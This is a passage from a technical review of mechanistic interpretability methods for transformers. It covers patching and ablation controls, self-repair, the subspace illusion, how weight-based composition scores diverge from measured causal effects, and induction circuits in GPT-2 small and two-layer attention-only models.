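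Interpreting Huang's correctly measured effects also required controls. Ablating one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, on examples Huang had not used to pick the heads, compared with 0.029 for five random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The effect was real, but the five heads also mattered for an unrelated arithmetic task. A test of whether their extra effect on the copying task exceeded chance gave a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat. A big effect may mean only that the model works badly in general without the head. A similar control for an edge would be a set of random edges between the same two layers.

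### What the counterfactual prompt holds constant

Patching can reveal only information that differs between the two prompts. In Nanda's example, the original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the counterfactual has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". In both prompts, the answer is a name, and the candidates are John and Mary. An edge that carries either of these facts sends the same information in both prompts, so patching it has no effect, even if the model could not answer without it.

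Wang and colleagues got opposite results for the same heads when they changed the counterfactual. They first patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the position of the repeated name had changed. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads that read from them. Patching with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions did under 8% as much. Together, the results indicate that these heads mostly send position information, which neither test could have shown alone.

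The choice of replacement values also affects automatic searches. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on small transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from known programs. The search did poorly with values from a counterfactual prompt, but it recovered the whole circuit at any threshold with zeros. The researchers still preferred counterfactual values on the language tasks, so the replacement that works best on a test case with a known answer may not be the best one for a trained model.

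### Removing a signal or restoring it

Wang and colleagues start from the original prompt and put in a value from the counterfactual, which researchers call noising. Denoising goes the other way: the model runs on the counterfactual prompt, and the researcher restores one value from the original. The two can disagree completely. Suppose the behaviour depends on two senders, and the output is 1 when the model behaves as it does on the original prompt and 0 otherwise:

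| | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both senders | output falls from 1 to 0 | output stays at 0 |
| Either sender is enough | output stays at 1 | output rises from 0 to 1 |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction as the noising effect minus the denoising effect, and shows that it measures how much a part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The interaction is 1 in the first row of the table and −1 in the second. In the indirect object circuit, the paper reports a positive interaction for the S-inhibition head 8.6 and a negative one for the name mover 9.9, whose role backup heads can fill.

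Noising and denoising each miss particular heads. Backup name movers score low under noising because the main name movers are still working. Duplicate-token and previous-token heads score near zero under denoising. For a previous-token head, this is expected from the induction circuit. Restoring its output, which encodes that the preceding word was "John", has no effect if the counterfactual sentence never mentions John again, because no later query matches the key.

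The gap between results from the two directions depends on the counterfactual. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each kind of effect and compared the rankings. For the indirect object task, the rank correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. They also prove that the interaction shrinks as the activations on the two prompts get closer, and vanishes if everything downstream responds linearly. Counterfactuals that change very little therefore give the most consistent results, but they also provide the least information.

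This problem is often absent in compiled models. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs from a standard benchmark, the interaction was effectively zero everywhere, so a method can pass the benchmark and still be unreliable on a trained model. These measurements are for whole heads, but edges should have the same problem, since patching an edge also changes one input to a nonlinear function and leaves the others fixed.

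The effects of ablating single parts aren't additive. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 3.68, less than when they ablated only the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit.

### The metric

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as a general increase in the logits of names. This is usually an advantage, but it makes edges that carry such information look unimportant. The metric also includes biases unrelated to the task. Nanda found that GPT-2 small's final layer favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit on any prompt, compared with a total difference of about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names exchanged removes this bias.

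A search that keeps only the parts of a model whose removal lowers performance will discard those that make the right answer less likely. When ACDC minimised the loss in logit difference on the indirect object task, it missed the negative name movers, because cutting their edges improved the score. With KL divergence, which increases with any change in the predictions, it found them only at very low thresholds. In its basic form, attribution patching can't use KL divergence. Syed and colleagues point out that the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and so is every estimated effect.

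Accuracy is a cruder measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. On the arithmetic task it got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the right answer still changed in both cases.

Averaging can also hide errors. If a patched model does better than the original on half the prompts and worse on the other half, the average loss may not change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore take the absolute change on each example before averaging. They warn that the proportion explained can still look too good. If the model is nearly always right and very confident, feeding it the counterfactual everywhere damages its performance so much that even a poor list of paths seems to recover almost all of it.

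### Self-repair

The most serious problem in testing a connection is that a trained model can make up for the loss, as the backup name movers do in the indirect object circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers together with the eight backups. The damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone.

Path patching doesn't prevent this kind of repair. Its last run lets everything after the receiver respond, so if patching the edge from 8.6 to 9.9 makes 9.9 copy the wrong name, heads in layers 10 and 11 can partly correct the output. The edge then looks weaker than it is. ACDC and edge ablation have the same problem, and a search with a threshold will drop such an edge.

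Self-repair is not limited to one circuit. McGrath and colleagues called it the Hydra effect in 2023, after observing that later layers compensate when one attention layer is missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on other text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributed 2 logits directly and replacing its output lowered the logit by only 0.5, later layers had repaired 1.5. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was never perfect and usually left a small but noticeable drop in the logit, so lowering the threshold can recover some of the hidden edges but also adds more false ones.

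Some of the repair comes from heads that stop opposing the answer. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, push down names that earlier heads have already promoted. If the name movers promote "Mary" less, these heads push it down less, and the logit recovers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) attribute 39% of the self-repair in the indirect object task to these two heads, and find that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. So if ablating a head has no effect, that doesn't prove another head does the same job.

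Researchers can deal with self-repair in two main ways. They can hold all later heads at their original values, which prevents compensation and shows what the sender contributes. But this gives little evidence of whether the model would answer differently without the sender. Or they can remove the suspected backup heads along with the sender, which requires knowing which heads might compensate.

Gong and colleagues automate the search for backup heads. Their method ablates each candidate head once in the intact model and once after removing a set of known heads, then ranks candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows. A head's importance in the intact model therefore does not raise its score. They also prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in the intact model, so testing heads one at a time may never find it.

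The method was tested by removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranking the other 141 heads. A random one of the eight known backups outranked a random other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 94% figure makes the ranking look cleaner than it is, because there are only 8 heads to find among 141 and a few errors near the top matter a lot. Average precision, which accounts for this, was 0.557, so the top of the list mixed true backups with other heads. As a control, the test was repeated after removing sets of three other heads that were at similar depths and did about as much damage. The backups then outranked other heads only 40% of the time, so the score depends on which heads are missing. The method works on heads and needs a starting set, but the same comparison would work for edges if each edge were tested before and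 after the removal.

### Patching and ablating the same circuit

The problems above predict that different interventions will disagree about the same circuit, and Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured such a disagreement. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, and five pairs of prompts about who gave what to whom, with the roles of the two names exchanged within each pair. For each pair, a search over all 336 heads and 28 MLPs looked for up to six parts whose values, when copied from the first prompt into a run on the second, gave the first prompt's answer. Khemais then set the same parts to zero on the first prompt and compared the two effects:

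| Names in the prompts | Share of the answer recovered by patching | Gap between the patching and ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 |

The gap was smallest for the pair where the search recovered the least. With Anna and Mike, patching six parts recovered the whole answer, so those parts were enough to produce it. But the model could largely do without them, since zeroing all six on both prompts left 76% of the difference between its outputs on the two prompts.

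This can happen when parts are redundant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse*, the companion to this study, proves that if several parts each carry enough of the signal to flip the answer, patching any one can flip it while ablating any one does not. This is the second row of the earlier table on noising and denoising.

The two procedures gave different numbers, but the cause of the gaps is unclear. The patching runs started from one prompt and the ablation runs from the other, and they also used different replacement values, so either difference could account for a gap. Khemais had no predicted value to compare the gaps with. The experiment covered one behaviour in one model, with five pairs of prompts, and it tested whole heads and MLPs rather than edges. Only one head appeared in all five circuits, although the prompt pairs differed in little more than the names.

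### The subspace illusion

Some experiments patch only part of a head's output, such as the single component 8.6.2, or a direction that an optimiser has found in a layer's activations. This is more precise than patching the whole output, but it can mislead in a different way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network. It has one input $x$ and three hidden units, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The network uses only $h_3$, because $h_1$ is not connected to the output and $h_2$ is always zero.

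Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run on $x = -1$, but only along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The difference between the runs along this direction comes entirely from $h_1$, which goes from 1 to −1. The patch spreads that change over both units, so $h_1$ becomes 0 and $h_2$ becomes −1. The output is now $2 \times (-1) + 1 = -1$, the same as for $x = -1$. The patch produces this output by activating $h_2$, which the network never uses, but the result makes it look as though the direction stores the input. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely would set them to −1 and 0, and the output would stay at 1.

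Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into the part that later weights read (here $h_2$) and the part they do not read ($h_1$), then patching along the first part alone. If the effect disappears, as it does here, the original result was an illusion. It is also a warning sign if the first part hardly varies across real inputs.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object task, patching along one direction in an MLP's activations reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. Patching a learned direction can therefore have a large effect at a place where patching the full activations has almost none.

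*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) repeats the argument that such results should not be taken at face value, because patching the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged, so the network does not produce the effect by itself. It also cites a 2024 reply arguing that these effects can still be meaningful. Their value depends largely on the researcher's goal. A researcher who wants to control the model has found a direction that works, whatever the model normally does with it, but has learned little about how the model completes the sentence about Mary and John, because the pathway is dormant on that sentence.

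Comparing the effect of patching one direction with that of patching the whole state is a useful check, but it isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even a direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than patching the whole state. Checking the size of the change doesn't help either, because a change along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two states, so it doesn't look unusual.

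Replacing a sender's whole output avoids this form of the illusion, because the sender produced the inserted vector on another prompt. When researchers patch a single component of that output, they also need to check that its strength varies between real prompts and that the receiver responds to that variation.

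## Why a weight score and a measured effect can differ

The exact expression for what one sender head adds to one attention score on one prompt shows how a composition score and a path patching result can differ.

### What a sender adds to one attention score

Take Q-composition, as in the edge from 8.6 to the queries of 9.9. At the destination position $i$, the sender attends to positions $k$ with weights $A_{ik}$. It reads the residual stream vector $x_k$ at each one, after layer normalisation divides it by a number $\sigma_k$, and writes the result at $i$. In a later layer, the receiver forms its query at $i$ and compares it with the key at each source position $j$, where the residual stream now holds $y_j$. Layer normalisation divides the receiver's inputs at the two positions by $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$. The sender therefore adds this amount to the receiver's attention score from $i$ to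 $j$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\tau_i\,\tau_j}\sum_k \frac{A_{ik}}{\sigma_k}\; x_k^\top\,(W_{OV}^{\text{sender}})^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{receiver}}\; y_j$$

The matrices include the fixed parts of layer normalisation. The QK matrix also includes GPT-2's division of every attention score by 8, the square root of a head's 64 dimensions.

| Factor | What it is | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $(W_{OV}^{\text{sender}})^\top W_{QK}^{\text{receiver}}$ | how the two heads' matrices fit together | weights |
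| $A_{ik}$ | where the sender attends | prompt |
| $x_k$ | what it finds there | prompt |
| $y_j$ | what the receiver compares its query with | prompt |
| $\sigma_k, \tau_i, \tau_j$ | the divisors in layer normalisation | prompt |

The Q-composition score measures the transpose of the matrix product in the first row, and transposing a matrix does not change its norm. The score therefore covers one of several factors. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) splits a head's query in the same way, into the direct contributions of earlier heads plus a remainder for the embeddings and MLPs.

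Patching the sender's output into the query replaces $A_{ik}$, $x_k$ and $\sigma_k$ with their values on the counterfactual prompt and leaves the keys unchanged. The attention score changes by roughly the difference between the sum computed with the counterfactual values and the sum computed with the original ones.

Compared with a measured effect, a weight score can be wrong in two ways. It can be low for a pair of heads that has a real effect, which is a miss, or high for a pair that has little or no effect, which is a false alarm.

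### The assumption that inputs are evenly spread

Write $M = (W_{QK}^{\text{receiver}})^\top W_{OV}^{\text{sender}}$ for the Q-composition product. Apart from the attention weights and divisors, each term in the sum is $y^\top M x$, where $x$ is a vector the sender reads and $y$ is a vector at a source position. If $x$ and $y$ vary independently of each other, the average square of this number is

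$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y^\top M x)^2\right] = \mathrm{tr}\left(M\,\Sigma_x\,M^\top\,\Sigma_y\right), \qquad \Sigma_x = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top], \quad \Sigma_y = \mathbb{E}[y y^\top]$$

The matrices $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ describe how large the vectors typically are along each direction. If the vectors have an average square of one along every direction, both matrices are the identity. The right-hand side is then $\mathrm{tr}(MM^\top) = \|M\|_F^2$, the squared numerator of the composition score.

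So the numerator gives the typical size of the sender's contribution in a model whose residual stream vectors are evenly spread and unrelated to one another, but vectors in real models are neither. An induction head's query matches a key because both carry information about the same token, so the two vectors are related in exactly the cases where the head performs induction. Squaring also removes the sign, so a sender that increases the receiver's attention to a token gets the same score as one that decreases it.

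Measured activations can replace the assumption of even spread. Let $G = R^\top R$, where $R$ is the receiver's matrix, and let $H = WW^\top$, where $W$ is the sender's OV matrix. Wang proves that the squared composition score equals

$$C^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(GH)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}$$

Here $H$ describes what the sender would write if its inputs were evenly spread. To get a score for a particular set of prompts, we can record the sender's actual outputs $s$ on them and replace $H$ with $\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$. This requires running the model but not intervening on it. The new score also reflects where the sender attends, because the recorded outputs depend on that.

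### A worked example in four dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions, with perpendicular directions $e_1$ to $e_4$. One sender writes along $e_1$ with gain 3 and along $e_2$ with gain 1. In pair A, the receiver reads $e_2$ with gain 1 and $e_3$ with gain 3. In pair B, the receiver reads $e_1$ with gain 3 and $e_3$ with gain 1.

The sender has 90% of its squared weight on $e_1$ and 10% on $e_2$. The receiver in pair A has 10% on $e_2$, the only direction it shares with the sender, so $C^2 = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ and the score is 0.1. The receiver in pair B has 90% on $e_1$, so $C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and the score is 0.9. The chance level in four dimensions is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, so pair A looks less connected than chance and pair B looks strongly connected.

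On prompts where the sender's input excites only its weaker component, the sender writes only along $e_2$. The receiver in pair A then picks up everything the sender writes, while the receiver in pair B picks up nothing.

The ranking can also change on less extreme prompts. Let $v_1$ be the average squared input to the sender's $e_1$ component and $v_2$ the same for $e_2$:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
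| Composition score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average squared response, evenly spread inputs | 1 | 81 |
| Average squared response, real inputs | $v_2$ | $81\,v_1$ |
| Score from recorded outputs, sender writing only along $e_2$ | 0.32 | 0 |

Pair A carries more than pair B when $v_2$ is more than 81 times $v_1$, which means inputs to the weaker component are typically more than nine times as large as inputs to the stronger one. That could happen if, for instance, the stronger component responds to French text and all the prompts are in English.

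Even with recorded outputs, pair A scores only 0.32, still below chance, because the receiver's gain of 3 on $e_3$ makes up most of the denominator. That gain matters only if something else in the model writes along $e_3$ on these prompts. The projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues, which ignores gains, gives both pairs 1, its chance value for two-dimensional subspaces of a four-dimensional space. This avoids ranking B above A but doesn't distinguish the pairs.

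Uneven inputs therefore cause both kinds of error. Pair A is a miss and pair B is a false alarm.

### How uneven the inputs are in real models

Several measurements show that residual stream vectors are unevenly spread, although the measurements differ on how unevenly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews work showing that the vectors of randomly chosen tokens tend to point in similar directions, and that a few coordinates take unusually large values. According to Wang, the two largest in GPT-2 are coordinates 447 and 138.

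*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) recorded 10 million activation vectors of each type from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank, which measures how many directions the variation spreads over, was about 90% of the available dimensions for the residual stream but about 60% for attention outputs. Assuming that activations vary evenly in all directions is therefore more accurate for what heads read than for what they write, at least on general text. Activations on the IOI sentences may use far fewer directions, because those sentences come from 15 templates and vary much less.

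*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examined the feature directions that sparse autoencoders found in GPT-2 small. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break an activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. Each layer's dictionary had 24,576 directions, unevenly arranged in the 768-dimensional space. This evidence is less direct because the calculation gives each direction equal weight, however often its feature occurs.

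Wang acknowledges that comparing scores with random rotations overstates the scores' significance when directions are uneven. Wang therefore reports only the sizes of scores that involve the embedding matrices and does not use those scores to select edges.

Measurements on individual heads come closer to the four-dimensional example. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split a receiver's QK matrix, including its bias terms, into 64 components and calculated what each one added to a given attention score. They treated as noise the largest set of components whose contributions summed to zero or less. In most cases 20 or fewer components remained, and often just two or three. The result was similar for IOI sentences and 256 unrelated snippets of text, so it is not specific to the IOI task. Which components remain depends on the prompt,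 while the composition score averages over all 64 with fixed weights.

The signals in these components can be very small. When Franco and Crovella removed one from a receiver's input, the length of the residual stream vector typically changed by less than 1%, and the cosine between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999. Yet the removal lowered the logit difference on almost all the edges they tested. *Talking Heads* reports a similar result for S-inhibition heads, where rescaling one component was enough to switch a name mover's attention to the other name. Both are real cases like pair A, in which a small share of what a head reads or writes carries the signal.

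Large products that do almost nothing may be just as common. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions of unrelated features overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes how this overlap makes weights hard to read directly. A summary of that work, *We would like to read a transformer's virtual weights*, notes that the matrix products include large connections that make no obvious sense. It identifies some of these as interference by estimating how much each weight affects what the model computes. For a subset of weights, it also measures how the loss changes when each is ablated. Both measures apply to connections between features, but a head's matrices carry many features at once, so the same overlaps add to its composition scores.

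### Where the sender attends

Even if the sender's inputs contain the right information at some position, the sender has to attend there to pass it on. In the IOI circuit, head 8.6 has to attend from "to" back to the second "John". If it puts 2% of its attention on that token, only 2% of the signal it could carry reaches name mover 9.9. The composition score is the same however much attention the head puts on that token.

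Heads often have nothing useful to attend to. Franco and Crovella note that a head usually puts its weight on the first token when it does not need to change the destination token, and they exclude these cases from their analysis. Elhage and colleagues observed that the value vectors at these positions are small, so the head writes little even though its attention weights sum to one. They therefore recommend plotting attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which shows how much information a head moves from each position.

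The sender also has to write at a position that the receiver uses. For K- and V-composition, this is a position the receiver attends to, or would attend to without the sender's contribution.

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so averaging over positions can weaken a signal but can't make it stronger than it is at its strongest position. Averaging therefore produces only false positives, where a pair of heads has a high weight score but a small measured effect.

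### Contributions that cancel in the softmax

The softmax depends only on differences between attention scores. Adding the same number $c$ to the scores of all source positions multiplies each exponential by $e^c$, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum:

$$\frac{e^{a_j + c}}{\sum_m e^{a_m + c}} = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}$$

A sender that changes the receiver's query therefore has an effect only if its contribution $c_{ij}$ differs between source positions. The tendency of random tokens to point the same way suggests that the vectors $y_j$ share a large common part. If they do, that part contributes about the same amount at every source position, and its contribution mostly cancels. The key bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to all keys, also cancels. It changes every source position's score by the same amount, so a method that counts contributions to attention scores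 will include a term that can't affect attention.

In K-composition, the sender's contribution cancels in the receiver's softmax if the sender writes the same vector at every source position, as it does when it attends to the first token from every position. This cancellation does not occur in V-composition because the receiver's values do not pass through its softmax.

Cancellation produces false alarms, but the softmax can also cause misses, because the effect of a change in one token's score depends on how close the competing scores are. Suppose a receiver is choosing between two tokens and a sender adds 1 to the score of one of them. If the scores were equal before, that token's share of attention rises from 50% to 73%. If it was already 6 ahead, its share rises only from 99.75% to 99.91%. A weak connection can therefore change the attention pattern more than a much stronger one does,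 if the scores it acts on are closer together.

Franco and Crovella's method traces contributions to the attention score, before the softmax. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead defines a signal's causal effect by the attention weight after the softmax. It reports circuits that are much less noisy than those from an earlier method, with no loss of causal effect on attention. The new method also identifies candidate signals more precisely, so the softmax may account for only part of the improvement.

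### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation doesn't change how one receiver's senders rank at a given position, but it makes scores harder to compare across receivers or positions. The *Primer* cites evidence that the residual stream vector's length grows exponentially through the layers. A head in layer 0 therefore supplies a smaller share of the input to a receiver in layer 11 than to one in layer 1, even if both connections have the same composition score. If that score is high, the later connection can be a false positive.

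The same problem makes chains of heads hard to score. Wang points out that each step from one head to the next adds another divisor that varies between prompts, so the uncertainty multiplies along the chain. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues warn against simple comparisons between paths through different layers.

Layer normalisation also lets a sender with a weight score of zero affect the receiver. Suppose the sender's output is perpendicular to everything the receiver reads and to the rest of the vector. Removing it shortens the vector, so layer normalisation divides the rest by a smaller number and the receiver's other inputs grow. If the sender's output was as long as everything else combined, removing it multiplies the receiver's attention scores by $\sqrt{2}$. A token whose score was 2 above that of its only competitor is now 2.83 above, and its share of attention rises from 88%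 to 94%. If the sender's output is a tenth as long as the whole vector, the scores change by only about half a percent. The effects that the weight score misses in this way should therefore be small for single heads, but they can add up when researchers ablate many heads at once.

### Routes through MLP layers

The composition score covers only the direct route between two heads, while path patching also includes the routes through the MLPs between them. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, linked heads are a median of five layers apart, so there are five MLPs between them and 32 possible routes, including the direct one.

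Weights alone do not determine what happens on the other routes. Wang scores how well a head's output matches a neuron's input direction, and how well the neuron's output direction matches what a later head reads. But the neuron applies a nonlinear activation function between the two, so how much a change in its input affects its output depends on the prompt. If the sender raises a neuron's input from −5 to −4, its output barely changes, because the activation function is nearly flat there. If it raises the input from 4 to 5, the output goes up by about 1. Elhage and colleagues restricted their analysis to models without MLPs partly because they could not multiply the weights straight through the activation function.

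Paths through MLPs mostly cause the weight score to miss interactions, because an MLP can convert the sender's output into something the receiver reads even when the two heads have little direct overlap. They can also cause false alarms, when an MLP writes the negative of the sender's output, cancelling it before it reaches the receiver.

Path patching can detect such a cancellation when an MLP does it but not when a later attention head does. The *Primer* describes convincing evidence that several heads in a small language model remove information written by a head in the first layer. Path patching holds the outputs of later heads at their original values, so a head that cancels the sender's output keeps cancelling the old output after the patch. The new output then reaches the receiver in full, and the edge looks important even if the model normally cancels whatever the sender writes. An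 MLP would respond to the patch and cancel the new output too, so the edge would look unimportant.

Edge ablation tests only the direct route between two heads. If a pair has a low score and no effect under edge ablation but a large effect under path patching, the heads probably interact through an MLP.

### From the attention pattern to the answer

Query and key composition scores concern only the receiver's attention, while the measured effect is usually a change in the logit difference. If the receiver shifts its attention between two tokens with similar value vectors, its output hardly changes. Even when its output does change, later layers may not use it or may compensate for the change through self-repair. In all of these cases, the weight score can be high even though the measured effect is small.

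Franco and Crovella compared removing a signal from only one receiver's input with removing it from the sender's output, which could affect every later part of the model. In a number of cases, removing it from the single input had the larger effect, which they attribute to other parts of the model modifying the signal downstream. In other cases, removing it from the sender's output had the larger effect, presumably because several receivers used the same signal.

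## Induction heads: what the weights predict and what interventions find

The induction circuit is the easiest test for a weight score because it depends on only one kind of connection, in which a previous-token head changes the keys of an induction head. Two-layer attention-only models are the best place to look for it because they have no MLPs and only first-layer heads can be senders.

### Two-layer attention-only models

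In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, a single first-layer head had K-composition scores well above chance with a few second-layer heads. The first-layer head mostly attends to the previous token, and the second-layer heads are the induction heads. The researchers saw no significant Q- or V-composition.

Because the composition score has no sign, Elhage and colleagues also multiplied the matrices along the whole key route and found that nearly all the eigenvalues of the product were positive. This is expected if the induction head attends more to a position when the token before it matches the current token. Like the score, this check uses only the weights, but it also tests whether a match raises or lowers attention.

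"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used an intervention to test whether V-composition was absent. The researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on some text and kept them fixed in later runs. In one run they saved each head's output without adding any outputs to the residual stream, so every head read only the embeddings. In the next run they inserted the saved outputs, so only routes through at most one head remained. Comparing the losses showed that routes through two heads, which depend on V-composition, had a small effect, as the low V-composition scores suggested.

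Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both the composition score and their projection kernel on another two-layer attention-only model. They considered the four pairs formed by the two strongest previous-token heads and the two strongest induction heads. The kernel was large for the two pairs that include the top induction head and small for all other pairs. The composition score was large for only one of those two pairs, and it was fairly high for many unrelated pairs.

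This favours the kernel, but the evidence comes from one small model, and nobody intervened to check which pairs of heads the model relies on. The kernel was also low for the second induction head with both previous-token heads. Either that head gets its information by another route, or the kernel missed the connection.

### Testing the simple account

In the simple account of induction, an induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account by path patching in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 was the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. The model adds position embeddings to queries and keys but never to the residual stream, so it could not use the alternative design, which passes positions between heads.

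They ran the model on 100,000 passages of web text. To test each account of the induction heads, they fed a different passage into every route through the heads that the account left out. They scored each account by the proportion explained, with 0% for an account in which the induction heads are irrelevant.

Researchers had earlier tested what appears to be the same model with causal scrubbing. Like path patching, this method feeds other text to the parts of a computation that are unimportant under the hypothesis being tested. Unlike path patching, it can also test claims about what a part does, such as the claim that head 0.0 matters only through the token immediately before each position.

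| Inputs the induction heads are allowed to use | Path patching | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Values restricted to the token's embedding | 64.1% | 90% |
| Queries restricted to the current token's embedding | 48.7% | 51% |
| Keys restricted to the previous-token head | 53.3% | 79% |
| All three restrictions at once | 28.2% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads added, reading the current or previous token | 48.6% | 62% |
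| Queries and keys extended to a window of three tokens | 55.2% | 76% |
| Final account | 73.5% | 89% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The causal scrubbing tests used only contexts ending in a token after which induction tends to help, and measured the change in average loss. The path patching tests used all tokens and measured the absolute change on each one, which is stricter. In both sets of tests, the simple account still captured only about a third of what the induction heads do.

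### The routes that the simple account left out

Much of the missing effect came from first-layer heads that attend to their own position. These heads write a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads read along with the embedding. When path patching allowed these routes, the score for queries rose from 48.7% to 72.6% and the score for values from 64.1% to 86.2%.

A smaller part came from matching the last two or three tokens, instead of only one, to earlier text. Induction heads can do this because some first-layer heads, especially 0.6, attend to several recent tokens.

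The last large gain in the path patching score, from 55.2% to 73.5%, came from letting the keys of head 1.5 use the token at the position itself. This head also copies earlier tokens when there is no matching context, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed by looking at individual tokens. In an article mentioning the "Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival", their restricted model was worse than the original at predicting words such as "Newport" once they had appeared, but better at predicting "Jazz", because the original model predicted "Folk" again.

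They also tested this explanation on subsets of the data. Based on the unexplained effects they report, the version with a three-token window accounts for about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, and about 46% on text where copying any earlier token helps. The same calculation on the full dataset gives 44%, but they report 55.2% elsewhere, so the contrast between the subsets is more reliable than the exact percentages.

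The causal scrubbing tests led to a different refinement. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, attending to another copy produces nearly the same output as attending to the token itself, so the researchers could treat these heads as if they always attended to their own position. Doing so raised the score from 76% to 86%. Allowing for a few cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as after "a" or "an", raised it to 89%.

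Neither set of experiments included composition scores for this model, so we have to infer from what each route involves whether it would have been detectable from the weights.

- **First-layer heads that attend to their own position** are ordinary senders, so a composition score can detect their connections to the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues' corrected chart, with its additional composition, fits the intervention results better than the one they first published, although their model was a different one. But the score would not reveal that these heads mostly send a copy of the current token, because that depends on where they attend.
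- **Matching several tokens** depends on how far back 0.6 attends, so its score with an induction head would not show this either.
- **Copying without a matching context** needs no sender at all. Head 1.5 can do it by comparing token embeddings with its own QK matrix, so no score for a pair of heads would show it. Multiplying the QK matrix by the embeddings on both sides might.

A researcher could therefore have found some of these connections from the weights, but could not have determined how much they matter. The highest K-composition scores would have supported the simple account, which explains 28% of the effect.

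### The same connection in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, different weight scores give different impressions of the connection from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5. *Talking Heads* found no component of this pair that stood out, unlike the S-inhibition component 8.6.2. A plausible reason is that a previous-token head has to indicate which of about 50,000 tokens came before, so its signal probably spreads over many components, whereas an S-inhibition head only has to indicate which of two names to avoid, which can fit along one direction.

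The projection kernel suits that kind of signal because it measures broad overlap. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked K-composition pairs in GPT-2 small by projection kernel and found pairs connecting previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads in the top 20. Fewer such pairs appear in the top 20 by composition score. But 4.11 also scores highly with many other later heads, as does 4.7, a head that mostly attends to its own position. A high kernel between 4.11 and an induction head therefore partly reflects that many later heads read what 4.11 writes.

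Wang recovered the connection between 4.11 and the induction heads with the composition score. He identified five induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10) by their attention on repeated random tokens, and for each one, 4.11 had the highest K-composition score of any possible sender. There are 60 to 84 possible senders, depending on the receiver's layer, so this is unlikely to be luck.

This is consistent with the finding in *Talking Heads* that known pairs don't reliably outscore random ones. Wang's ranking compares senders for one fixed receiver, which removes differences between receivers, such as how many directions their weight is spread over. A researcher who already knows the induction heads can use the score to find their previous-token head, but finding the pair among all 9,504 pairs is harder.

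### Grouping heads into communities

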